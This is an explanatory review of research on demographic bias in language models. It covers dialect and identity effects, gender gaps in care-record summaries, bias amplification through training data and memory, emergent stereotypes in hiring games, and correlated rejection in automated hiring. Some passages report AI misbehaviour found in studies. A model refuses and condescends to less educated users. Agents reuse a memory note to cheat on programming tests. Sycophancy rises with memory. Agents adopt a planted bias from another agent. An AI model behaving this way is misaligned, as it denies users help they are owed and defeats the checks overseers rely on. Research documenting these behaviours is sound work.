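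This is good evidence that a name alone had little effect on the quality of ChatGPT's answers in 2024. But Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing names can't capture differences in how groups write or what they ask about. Their result is therefore compatible with the findings on dialect.

Information about a user's education had a larger effect in an experiment on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On the 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers. On the 1,000 science questions, GPT-4 was not significantly less accurate for less educated users.

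Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the accompanying biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some refusals were condescending or imitated broken English. The biographies were often caricatures, though. Few people describe their schooling before asking a science question, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could gather the same information over time.

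Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect. They had Gemma 3 12B complete about 2,200 sentences on sensitive topics and counted "soft refusals", in which it avoided the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. The model gave 630 soft refusals when the user claimed to be a Black man, but 116 when the instruction was in African American English and 16 when it was in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They conclude that users do better by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

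The study's own counts suggest that much of the difference came from including a biography at all, although the Black biography clearly led to soft refusals most often. An instruction in standard English with no biography led to 95 soft refusals, slightly fewer than African American English did. The White and Singaporean biographies together led to 848, or about 19% of their prompts. Qwen 3, the other model tested, never refused.

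This experiment also used dialect in only one invented sentence of instructions, and such imitations can understate the problem. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which African American English lowered models' scores on reasoning questions considerably more when people wrote it than when a program inserted dialect features by rule.

*Same child, different risk* cites a study by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial LLMs repeated debunked medical claims about race. Such answers can harm Black patients even if every user receives the same ones, so comparing answers between users would not reveal the harm.

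A model's bias in medical answers is also a poor guide to its bias in other uses. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight models in nine areas of use. For one medical test, they changed the patient's gender and ethnicity in clinical questions and converted the gaps in accuracy into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.81 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.36. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.76 on these questions but 0.25 on a test of personalised education, while a small Llama model scored 0.18 on the medical questions and 0.87 on the education test.

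### Letters and care records

A generated document can affect people who have never used a model. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study by Kaplan and colleagues of recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5. Letters for men contained significantly more words about assertiveness, independence and achievement, while letters for women used more language about relationships with others.

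GPT-3.5 is an old model, and this comparison covers the wording of the letters, not its effect on readers. Bohren and colleagues measured such an effect on hiring managers, but they had deliberately created the differences between their letters.

The most detailed evidence on records comes from social care in London. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people and used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped copy of each, leaving out cases where the swap would change the meaning, such as a history of mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

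Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma, another model from 2024, produced 3,702 summaries for each gender, with these word counts:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Summaries about men were more negative in tone, which could help them here because councils allocate care according to need. One summary described a man as having a "complex medical history", while the summary for an otherwise identical woman described her as living in a town house. Summaries about women also used "despite" more often, for example to describe a woman as managing well despite her limitations.

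On average, men's summaries had only about 0.18 more physical health terms each, or one extra term in every five or six summaries. A typical pair of summaries would therefore give a care manager little reason to treat the man and woman differently. The risk comes from the minority of summaries that leave out something important.

### Following one record

In one of Rickman's pairs of summaries, a person went to hospital after a fall. The man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only the fall and "subsequent health complications". The table shows the steps from the woman's record to a decision about her care. The last two steps are hypothetical, because Rickman did not study care decisions.

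| Step | What happens | What an audit of this step alone would find |
|---|---|---|
| A social worker writes the record | The record includes all three illnesses | A complete record |
| Gemma summarises it | The three illnesses become "complications" | No false statement, unless the auditor also tests a male version |
| A care manager reads the summary | She judges the case less urgent | Equal treatment of men and women with identical summaries |
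| The council reviews its decisions | Women receive somewhat less care | A gap that differences in need might explain |

Checking summaries for invented facts would not help much either, because the gender differences came mainly from omissions. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a diagnosis missing from the original.

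A care manager who reads the full record or visits the woman could discover the illnesses. Rickman expects a visit to reduce the effect of a poor summary but doubts that it would eliminate the effect. Care records can cover decades, and staff use summaries because they don't have time to read everything, so they are most likely to miss an omission when the record is too long for them to read in full.

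Very few studies follow a generated document to its final outcome. Researchers could next show care managers the paired summaries and ask how many hours of care each person needs. To measure the real effect, they would have to follow actual cases and keep both the original record and the summary, to compare people with the same needs.

### When models narrow the gap

Models can also help people avoid unfair treatment by others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research showing that native English speakers tend to regard non-native speakers as less intelligent, competent and trustworthy. Findings by Röttger and colleagues on AI-assisted political texts suggest that a non-native speaker could avoid some of this prejudice by having a model correct a job application.

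The people with the most to gain may not get the best help, since less educated non-native speakers received the worst answers in the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. But correcting a letter is a different task, and a model could do it well even if it treats users unequally when answering science questions.

The same help can also harm speakers of a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found unrequested corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used their dialect. A person may want standard English in a job application but not in a message to a friend.

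Developers can reduce some of these biases too. In the same paper, adjusting the models' internal activity while they were running made them continue text in the matching dialect more often and largely preserved their standard English. Kondapally and colleagues instead trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, which reduced the gap for some traits but increased it for others. For care records, the simplest remedy may be to choose a different model, since Llama 3 showed none of the differences found in Gemma.

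It is harder to judge whether generated records are fairer than the ones they replace, because people also write biased notes. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care* gives the example of staff who label a female patient "demanding", which may affect how others treat her symptoms. Rickman compared models with one another but not with social workers. If social workers would have left out even more of women's illnesses, Gemma's summaries could be biased and still be an improvement.

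## Bias carried forward by training data, memory and past decisions

When a model's summary of a care record leaves out a woman's delirium, the omission can affect later decisions as well as the first. The summary goes into her file, and the next model to summarise the file may work from it instead of the original notes. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's biased output becomes input to the same model or a later one.

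Researchers have studied three feedback loops that can carry bias forward. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, assistants store notes about past conversations and use them in later ones, and models that make a series of decisions learn from the outcomes of earlier decisions. Bias can pass through an assistant's memory into the next conversation, much sooner than the months it takes to reach a new model through training data.

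### Generated text in training data

Models now write a growing part of the web text that developers use for training. A simple equation shows when this makes a bias grow. Let b(0) be the bias in human-written text, say an excess of ten percentage points in how often doctors are men. A model that learns from this text multiplies the bias by a, and its output then makes up a share s of the next model's training data. The rest is human-written text with the original bias. The bias in each new set of training data is:

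b(t+1) = (1 − s)·b(0) + s·a·b(t)

The equation is only an illustration, and its values here are invented. If half the data is generated and each model exaggerates the bias by 20% (s = 0.5, a = 1.2), the bias rises from 10 points to 11, then to 11.6, and settles at 12.5, or 1.25 times its starting value. If 90% of the data is generated and the exaggeration is the same, s·a is 1.08 and the bias reaches 36 points after ten generations. Whenever models exaggerate a bias and s·a is 1 or more, the bias keeps growing until the text contains no female doctors. If each model instead halves the bias (a = 0.5) and half the data is generated, the bias falls to 6.7 points.

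The human-written part may change too, since readers can pick up a bias from generated text and repeat it in their own writing.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) prove a more general result in *Data Feedback Loops*. They assume that each model adds at most a fixed amount of bias, δ, to the bias already in its training data. If every round adds m human-made examples and k model-made ones to a growing dataset, the total increase in bias cannot exceed δ·(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. With equal numbers of both, a model that adds up to two points per round can raise the bias by at most four points. With nine model-made examples for each human-made one, the limit is 20 points. The increase is limited because the amount each model can add does not grow with the existing bias, whereas in the simpler equation it does.

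The size of δ depends partly on how a model chooses its answers. Always choosing the most likely answer adds more bias than choosing at random in proportion to the data, because it can turn a 70/30 split into 100/0. In a loop, the next model then learns from this exaggerated output.

In experiments by Taori and Hashimoto, feedback considerably increased the gender bias of a program that labels who is doing what in a photograph. Feedback also made a language model's text more toxic and repetitive, though less so when the model chose its words with some randomness.

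### Experiments with repeated training

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the language model GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write articles, trained the next version on those, and continued for ten generations. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the real articles and to 67.6% by the sixth generation of training on generated ones, then levelled off.

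Political leaning differs from ethnicity or sex, but the experiment shows that balanced training data may not stop a model's existing bias from growing. The bias probably grows more slowly in newer systems than in this experiment. GPT-2 is a very old model, and the researchers had it always choose the most likely next word, the method that Taori and Hashimoto found less stable.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report the most detailed experiment on gender in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write its own versions, each starting with the first few words of a real biography, and trained it further on these. They repeated the process five times.

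After each round of training on generated text, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The researchers compared how often it was right about men and about women in each profession, squared the differences and averaged them. This score rose from 13.2 before the training to 19.4 after five rounds. The model became relatively worse at recognising male nurses and female professors, so it was exaggerating existing associations.

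The researchers call this "fairness collapse" and argue that it begins before the usual quality measures get worse. Their figures support this for the first round, when the bias score rose by a fifth while the model's result on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round the test result had fallen to 32.1%, which a developer would notice. Another quality measure, how well the model predicted its training text, kept improving, but this is weak evidence of quality because the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text, much of which a model had written.

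Not every measure of bias got worse. In a test with pairs of sentences, the model preferred the stereotyped version 57.8% of the time at the start and 55.6% at the end. In another version of the experiment, the model was given three sample biographies and wrote entirely new ones. The bias score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored only 24.6% on the knowledge test, about what guessing would achieve, so the lower bias score doesn't show that the model had become fairer.

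When biographies began with real words, bias grew more slowly and less regularly if each round started from the model trained on human-written text instead of the previous round's model. Proskurina and colleagues note that they tested only gender bias, and only in English, and that larger models may behave differently.

### Minority patterns that disappear

Repeatedly training models on earlier models' output can also remove a group from the data. A model's output is a sample of what it has learned, and a sample can miss rare things. If an expression appears in one of every 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that a set of 1,000 generated documents won't contain it. A model trained only on that set can't learn the expression, and neither can any later model in the chain.

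Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied chains of image generators in which each model learned from its predecessor's pictures. The outputs gradually converged on the majority. In one experiment with celebrity photographs, the generated pictures were also used to train classifiers, each of which supplied labels for the next. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority group disappeared completely. Some of these harms arose even when the original dataset was unbiased.

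Dialects could be especially vulnerable. African American English is already rare in training data, and when a prompt is in the dialect, models tend to continue in standard English, so their output would contain even less of it.

A group's share of the training data can also shrink because a model serves its members badly. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* describes a loop in which poorly served users ask the model fewer questions, so the developer has fewer of their conversations to learn from. The next model may then serve them even worse. Removing generated text from the training data would not stop this loop, because it also depends on those users using the model less.

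### What can break the training loop

In most of these experiments, models learned mainly from their predecessors' output, and nobody corrected the bias between rounds. Commercial developers can intervene in several ways.

They can keep human-written text in the data. Taori and Hashimoto's limit shows why this text helps, but keeping it is not always enough. When Wang and colleagues kept real articles in the data, the political drift stopped in the version that started from balanced articles but not in one that started from only centrist articles. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety in a model's output but did not stop it.

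Developers can also filter generated text out of the training data. Google researchers once put watermarks in the company's online translations so that its translation model would not learn from its own output. Without a watermark, filtering is much harder, because no one can reliably distinguish generated text from human writing. Developers can instead select training examples regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them. Wyllie and colleagues reduced the unfairness by assembling training batches that represented each combination of traits, such as sex and ethnicity. The method requires labels for those traits, which ordinary web text lacks.

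Post-training is probably the most important safeguard, and it can reduce *a* in the equation to below 1. When Gadhia and colleagues followed OLMo 3 through its training, each stage of post-training made female characters more likely, and in some hiring tests newer models are biased in the opposite direction from older ones. If the loop had been strong enough to overwhelm such corrections, measured bias should have grown from one generation of models to the next.

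Post-training doesn't remove every bias, and it can add new ones. *Monocultural Biases (2026)* reports that post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to hire older workers. Text generated by today's models passes on their patterns, such as overrepresenting women in many jobs and depicting almost all housekeepers as Hispanic. If developers correct only the stereotypes that appear in standard tests, others could grow.

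The experiments show that repeated training can strengthen a bias under certain conditions, but they are not evidence that this is happening in the models people use now.

### Prejudice in an assistant's memory

Many assistants have a long-term memory that stores parts of past conversations. When the user asks something new, a program looks up the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model itself does not change, but past conversations can affect its answers.

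*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* uses the term "memory bias" for cases where an assistant draws a conclusion about someone once, such as "likely low income", and uses it in every later interaction. The assistant then treats the guess as a fixed fact about the person. A request to correct official records will not change the guess, because no official record contains it.

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how memory affects a model's judgements about other people. They wrote 3,776 scenarios in nine domains: race, gender, age, income, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. In each scenario, a model scores something about a person from 0 to 100, such as a worker's salary level or a borrower's reliability. The scenarios come in sets, and those within a set differ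 only in the person's group.

The measure of bias is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores:

GBV = √( (1/K) · Σ (sₖ − s̄)² )

Here K is the number of groups in a domain, sₖ is the average score of group k, and s̄ is the average across groups. For example, before any conversations, DeepSeek-V3.1's average salary scores were 56 for Asian, 51 for White, 42 for Hispanic and 39 for Black workers, which gives a GBV of about 6.9. The GBV would be zero if all four groups had the same average. It measures how far apart the groups are but not which of them the model favours.

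The researchers combined six models with three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta, which differ in how they store and retrieve past conversations. Each combination went through 100 turns in which a simulated user asked questions from a standard academic test. After every 20 turns, the researchers ran the bias scenarios and kept the answers out of the memory.

In up to 30% of turns in these conversations, another model, GPT-5-nano, rewrote the user's question to include a biased remark without changing the academic problem. The user might complain about an older colleague who couldn't cope with new software, express patronising concern for a group, or state a stereotype as if it were a statistical fact. The experiment tests how a model handles a user's prejudice. It does not show how often real users make such remarks, and a user who made one in every third or fourth question would be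 unusual.

With these remarks in memory, bias grew most in larger models with openly available weights, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, remained fairly stable even at the highest rate. Ma and colleagues suggest that Llama was stable because it is worse at picking up cues from context, including the user's prejudices.

The researchers then planted remarks about one domain at a time and tested for bias in all nine. After 80 turns, bias had increased in 70.19% of the combinations in which the remarks and the test concerned different domains. For example, remarks that poor people are unreliable were often followed by lower hiring scores for racial minorities. The 70.19% figure includes increases of any size, and random fluctuation alone would produce increases in about half of the combinations. Remarks about age, however,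 often reduced the other biases, perhaps because they made the model focus on speed and efficiency.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was a permanent instruction to ignore stereotypes. It helped only a little, and sometimes the model overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups, which also increases the GBV. With LangMem, the instruction reduced the growth in bias by 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3.

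Tagging was the more successful remedy. A separate model with no memory of its own inspects the stored exchanges and attaches a warning to any that seem biased, naming the type and direction of the bias. The main model still receives these exchanges, but they are labelled as prejudice instead of appearing as ordinary background. The table shows how much the average GBV across the nine domains rose over 80 turns when 30% of turns contained a biased remark.

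| Model and memory system | No remedy | Tagging by Llama 3.2 3B | Tagging by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The memory system mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek's bias grew more than three times as much with Mem0 as with Letta, and Claude did slightly worse than DeepSeek when both used LangMem.

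Tagging by DeepSeek roughly halved the growth in every row but did not eliminate it, while tagging by the small Llama model sometimes made it worse. Across individual pairs of domains, tagging by DeepSeek reduced bias in 72.6% of cases. It may work less well outside the experiment, where prejudice can be subtler than in remarks written to a template.

### Memory without planted remarks

Some experiments suggest that memory can distort a model's answers even when the user has said nothing prejudiced. *The Personalization Trap (2025)* describes tests of emotional understanding in which models had a stored profile of the user. The questions were about other people, so the user's background should not have affected the answers, but they varied with the profile in ways that favoured users from privileged backgrounds.

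*Beyond Similarity (2026)* reports that true memories from ordinary conversations influence unrelated tasks. The average failure rate on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 19.3% without memory and between about 37.5% and 44.9% with it. An AI assistant with this tendency might come to agree with a recruiter's prejudices, although the experiment did not test that.

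In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) wrote notes after harmless tasks and then applied them too broadly. One note, a procedure for repairing software tests, later led agents to cheat on other programming tasks. A filter that searches memory for harmful content would have missed these notes, because each was harmless in the task it came from. A note such as "the client preferred candidates from local universities" could do similar damage if an agent applied it to every vacancy, but the experiments did not examine hiring.

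None of this evidence shows that prejudice against a group grows by itself through ordinary use. Researchers could test for that by repeating the experiment by Ma and colleagues with real users' conversations instead of the planted remarks.

When several agents work together, their shared conversation also acts as a memory. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm (2026)* reports that in chains of four agents, bias grew from one agent to the next, and grew more when each agent could read all the earlier answers instead of only the last one. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* describes a simulated hiring panel in which researchers instructed one agent to be biased by ethnicity. The other agents adopted the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instruction. Here too the researchers introduced the bias deliberately, but the result suggests that fixing the biased agent may not be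 enough if its opinions remain in the shared conversation.

### A new bias from a model's own decisions

Repeated training and memory mostly preserve or strengthen existing biases, but a model can also form new ones about groups it has never heard of. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had LLMs play a game that psychologists had previously used with people. The researchers told each model that it was a hiring consultant in the invented town of Toma City, whose residents came from the villages of Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.

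In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and chose among four applicants, one from each village. It was then told whether the person had been a good fit, and earned a point if so. The 20 jobs were of four types, ranging from lawyers and bankers to janitors and dishwashers. In the standard version, applicants from every village had a 90% chance of success in every job.

The models nevertheless came to give particular types of job to applicants from particular villages. On an index that rises as each group becomes concentrated in its own set of jobs, the models scored 1.39, compared with 0.84 for people and 0.25 for random assignment. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the study covered 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 sorted the applicants most strongly.

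The bias came from what happened during the game, not from the names themselves. When the researchers gave five of the models single vacancies with no earlier rounds to learn from, they found no sign that the models associated any village with a type of job.

Anyone who learns from experience has to choose between exploring, by trying an option they know little about, and exploiting, by repeating one that has worked. Suppose a model initially estimates that a lawyer from any of four villages has a one-half chance of being good, and its first choice, a Tufa, succeeds. By a common rule of thumb, its estimate for the Tufa rises to two-thirds, while the others stay at one-half. It picks a Tufa again, probably succeeds again, and its estimate rises further. It never gathers the evidence that lawyers from the other three villages would have done just as well.

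Failures have a similar effect. If the first Tufa lawyer does badly, which happens 10% of the time, the estimate falls to one-third and the model tries an Aima lawyer, who will probably succeed. The model then keeps choosing Aima lawyers, so one unlucky result can exclude the whole Tufa village from legal work. A model that also generalises from lawyers to bankers will exclude the village from more jobs.

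This harms only the applicants. The employer would not notice anything wrong, because all applicants are equally able and any way of choosing among them leads to about 36 good hires out of 40. Because early luck varies, a village that gets most of the legal jobs in one game may get none in the next, so an average over many games could show no bias against anyone.

Newer and larger models in the same family generally sorted applicants more strongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, which helps with most tasks but here leads them to stop exploring too soon. The same progress makes models look fairer on standard tests, where they give a single answer and get no feedback.

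The game is much simpler than real hiring. An employer may wait months to learn whether someone was a good choice, and a résumé contains far more than the name of a village. Simple games in which agents give up nothing by their choices can also exaggerate how much a group label matters. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group (2026)*, agents belonging to two arbitrary groups shared out points, and the effect of the label fell from about six points to two once agents could keep the points for themselves. Still, when giving meant losing points they could have kept, the history that agents had seen had a larger effect than the label in 11 of 15 models.

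### Getting a model to try other groups

More information about each applicant reduces the sorting, especially when it seems relevant. Wu and colleagues tested this with a different task, asking models to assign refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, to near the level of random assignment for most models. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Models from Google and Anthropic still scored around 0.6 with the additional information.

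Making success rarer also helped, because a model whose picks keep failing tries other groups. When applicants had only a 10% chance of success, GPT-4o's choices were close to random. But with the model's own estimates of realistic success rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its index rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned before answering.

General appeals to fairness worked less well than a concrete reward. The researchers told the models that the mayor would give a bonus for variety, equal to 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same village whom the model had already hired for that type of job. The first hire from a village for a type of job therefore earned one extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, every model except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random assignment would.

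The bonus leads to fewer successful hires if the groups really do differ in how well they suit the jobs, for example because one has had less access to training. The researchers confirmed this in a further test. An employer who used such a bonus with real ethnic groups would also be treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity, and so might face a claim of direct discrimination.

Keeping group membership out of the record the model learns from may be simpler. If the record shows only that the model's last three hires succeeded, and not where they came from, the model can't generalise about the Tufa. But names, postcodes and schools can also reveal group membership. An employer could add some exploration without using group membership by choosing at random among applicants with about equal qualifications.

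## The same people rejected by many employers

When one employer's model stops choosing lawyers from a particular village, those lawyers can apply elsewhere, but this doesn't help if the other employers use the same model or one that makes similar choices. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar models "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can ruin. For applicants, the main danger is systemic rejection, in which every employer they apply to turns them down.

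*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) began the formal study of this problem. Some of the conditions for it already exist. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that in May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies used hiring software from one vendor, HireVue.

### The arithmetic of correlated decisions

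Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, one applicant in 1,024 is rejected by all ten (0.5¹⁰). If they all make identical decisions, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, and the average applicant still gets five acceptances, but when the decisions are identical, all the acceptances go to the same half of the applicants.

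Partial agreement between employers also has a large effect. Suppose half of the applicants face a 75% chance of rejection at every employer and the other half face 25%. The overall rejection rate is still 50%, but about 2.8% of applicants would be rejected by all ten of ten employers, almost 30 times as many as if the decisions were independent. The same pattern would appear whether the employers shared a prejudice or correctly recognised weak applicants, so a high rate of systemic rejection alone is not evidence of discrimination.

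The effect of a small bias also depends on how much employers' decisions agree. In the table, every employer rejects 50% of one group and 55% of another. The impact ratio is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule.

| Decisions by ten employers | Rejected by all ten, per 10,000 in the favoured group | Per 10,000 in the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 25 | 15 |
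| Identical | 5,000 | 5,500 | 500 |

When the ten decisions are independent, members of the second group are about two and a half times as likely to be rejected all ten times, but this happens to hardly anyone in either group. When the decisions are identical, the ratio falls to 1.1, but the number of additional people in the second group who are rejected all ten times rises from 15 to 500.

### Ten language models judge the same applicants

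In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona measured how often LLMs agree on whom to reject. They tested ten models with openly available weights, each from a different developer, before and after post-training. For each of 76 occupations, most of which usually require a bachelor's degree, they set up ten contests in which the model chose which of two invented applicants to interview for one vacancy. They drew the applicants' skills, degrees and job titles from data on real careers.

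One applicant in each contest had eight versions, which varied by name (distinctively Black or White, and a man's or a woman's) and by a graduation date that implied an age of 35 or under, or 45 or over. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the order of the applicants reversed in half the runs. The researchers counted an applicant as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

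| Systemic rejection | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Group with the lowest rate | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Group with the highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |

For comparison, if each of the ten models independently had an even chance of choosing either applicant, at least nine would reject a given applicant about 1% of the time.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. How well the applicants' skills, degrees and previous jobs matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% afterwards. Race, sex and age together explained 1.5% before and 1.6% afterwards. When models all give qualifications more weight, they will more often rate the same applicant in a pair as weaker.

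The differences between groups come from bias, because the eight versions of each applicant had identical qualifications. Age had the largest effect. The systemic rejection rate averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. All ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, and post-training had shifted eight of them further against older people. Most of the models slightly favoured Black and female applicants, so the experiment gives no reason to think that these models would jointly exclude either group.

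The researchers also followed one model, OLMo, through the stages of post-training. Its bias against older applicants doubled from about five to ten percentage points when it learned from examples of good answers. The same stage also did the most to make its choices follow applicants' qualifications. If this holds for other models, developers can't avoid the added bias by skipping that stage without also losing the improvement.

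The 17.3% figure does not mean that 17.3% of applicants would be rejected by every employer. An applicant whom every model chose 45% of the time would count as systemically rejected, but would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of losing ten independent contests in a row. All ten models also compared the same two people for the same vacancy, whereas a real applicant faces different rivals at each employer.

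The format of the task also affects the rejection rates. When the researchers had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the groups' systemic rejection rates were below 1% before post-training and between 47% and 55% afterwards. Older applicants again did worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a shared age bias in these models than of how many people they would exclude.

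### Models that make the same mistakes

LLMs often agree even when they are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 LLMs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models answering different questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

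Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An employer who switches from one leading model to another may therefore change fewer decisions than expected.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated groups of employers with the same vacancy, where each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its LLM scored highest. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). With 20 employers using different LLMs, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same LLM, they would interview the same quarter, and 75% would get none.

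Systemic rejection was thus much less common when employers used different LLMs than it would be if they all used the same one, but still far more common than if their decisions were independent. Some of the people who got no interview were probably unsuitable for the job. The newest models in the simulation date from late 2024. More accurate models shared more errors, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models differ more from one another.

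### Four million real applications

The best evidence from real hiring comes from older technology. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The employers all used software from the company pymetrics that screened applicants by how they played online games.

These screening programs were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather than generative models. Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 led to a recommendation. About 42% of applications received no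 recommendation, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of those from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers' own aggregate, which combines the ratios for the separate positions, was 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.87 for Asian applicants. All three ratios pass the four-fifths rule.

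But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact, meaning that they failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. The combined figures had hidden these failures because other positions had better ratios. The failures occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every classifier before using it.

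If the recommendation rates for Black and Asian applicants to those positions had matched that of the most successful group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended. The gaps between men and women were much smaller. Fewer than 2% of positions showed adverse impact against women, and only one position showed it against men.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If decisions were independent, the average rejection rate would lead to roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the actual rate was significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

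The 4% figure covers applicants of all races. It represents only about 20 people, because 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position.

One cause of the agreement was that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Also, 42 of its models served more than one employer, so some applicants could receive the same score twice. But few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so most of the agreement came from separate models that scored the same game results similarly.

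Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by large US employers were about as correlated as if each employer had decided independently. They suggest that the excess they found may be distinctive to a central screening system. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applications to be equally strong. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters would probably agree about some of them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell whether pymetrics had repeatedly rejected good candidates or weak ones.

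They could, however, calculate what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but nobody applies for 495 jobs. When the researchers limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

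### What carries over to generative models

The results show that separate models from one vendor can reject the same people, and that the overall ratio can be acceptable even when the ratios at particular employers are not. Both can happen however the screening software works, but the size of the effects depends on the software, so LLMs won't necessarily produce adverse impact at 10.6% of positions or reject 4% of people who apply to ten jobs.

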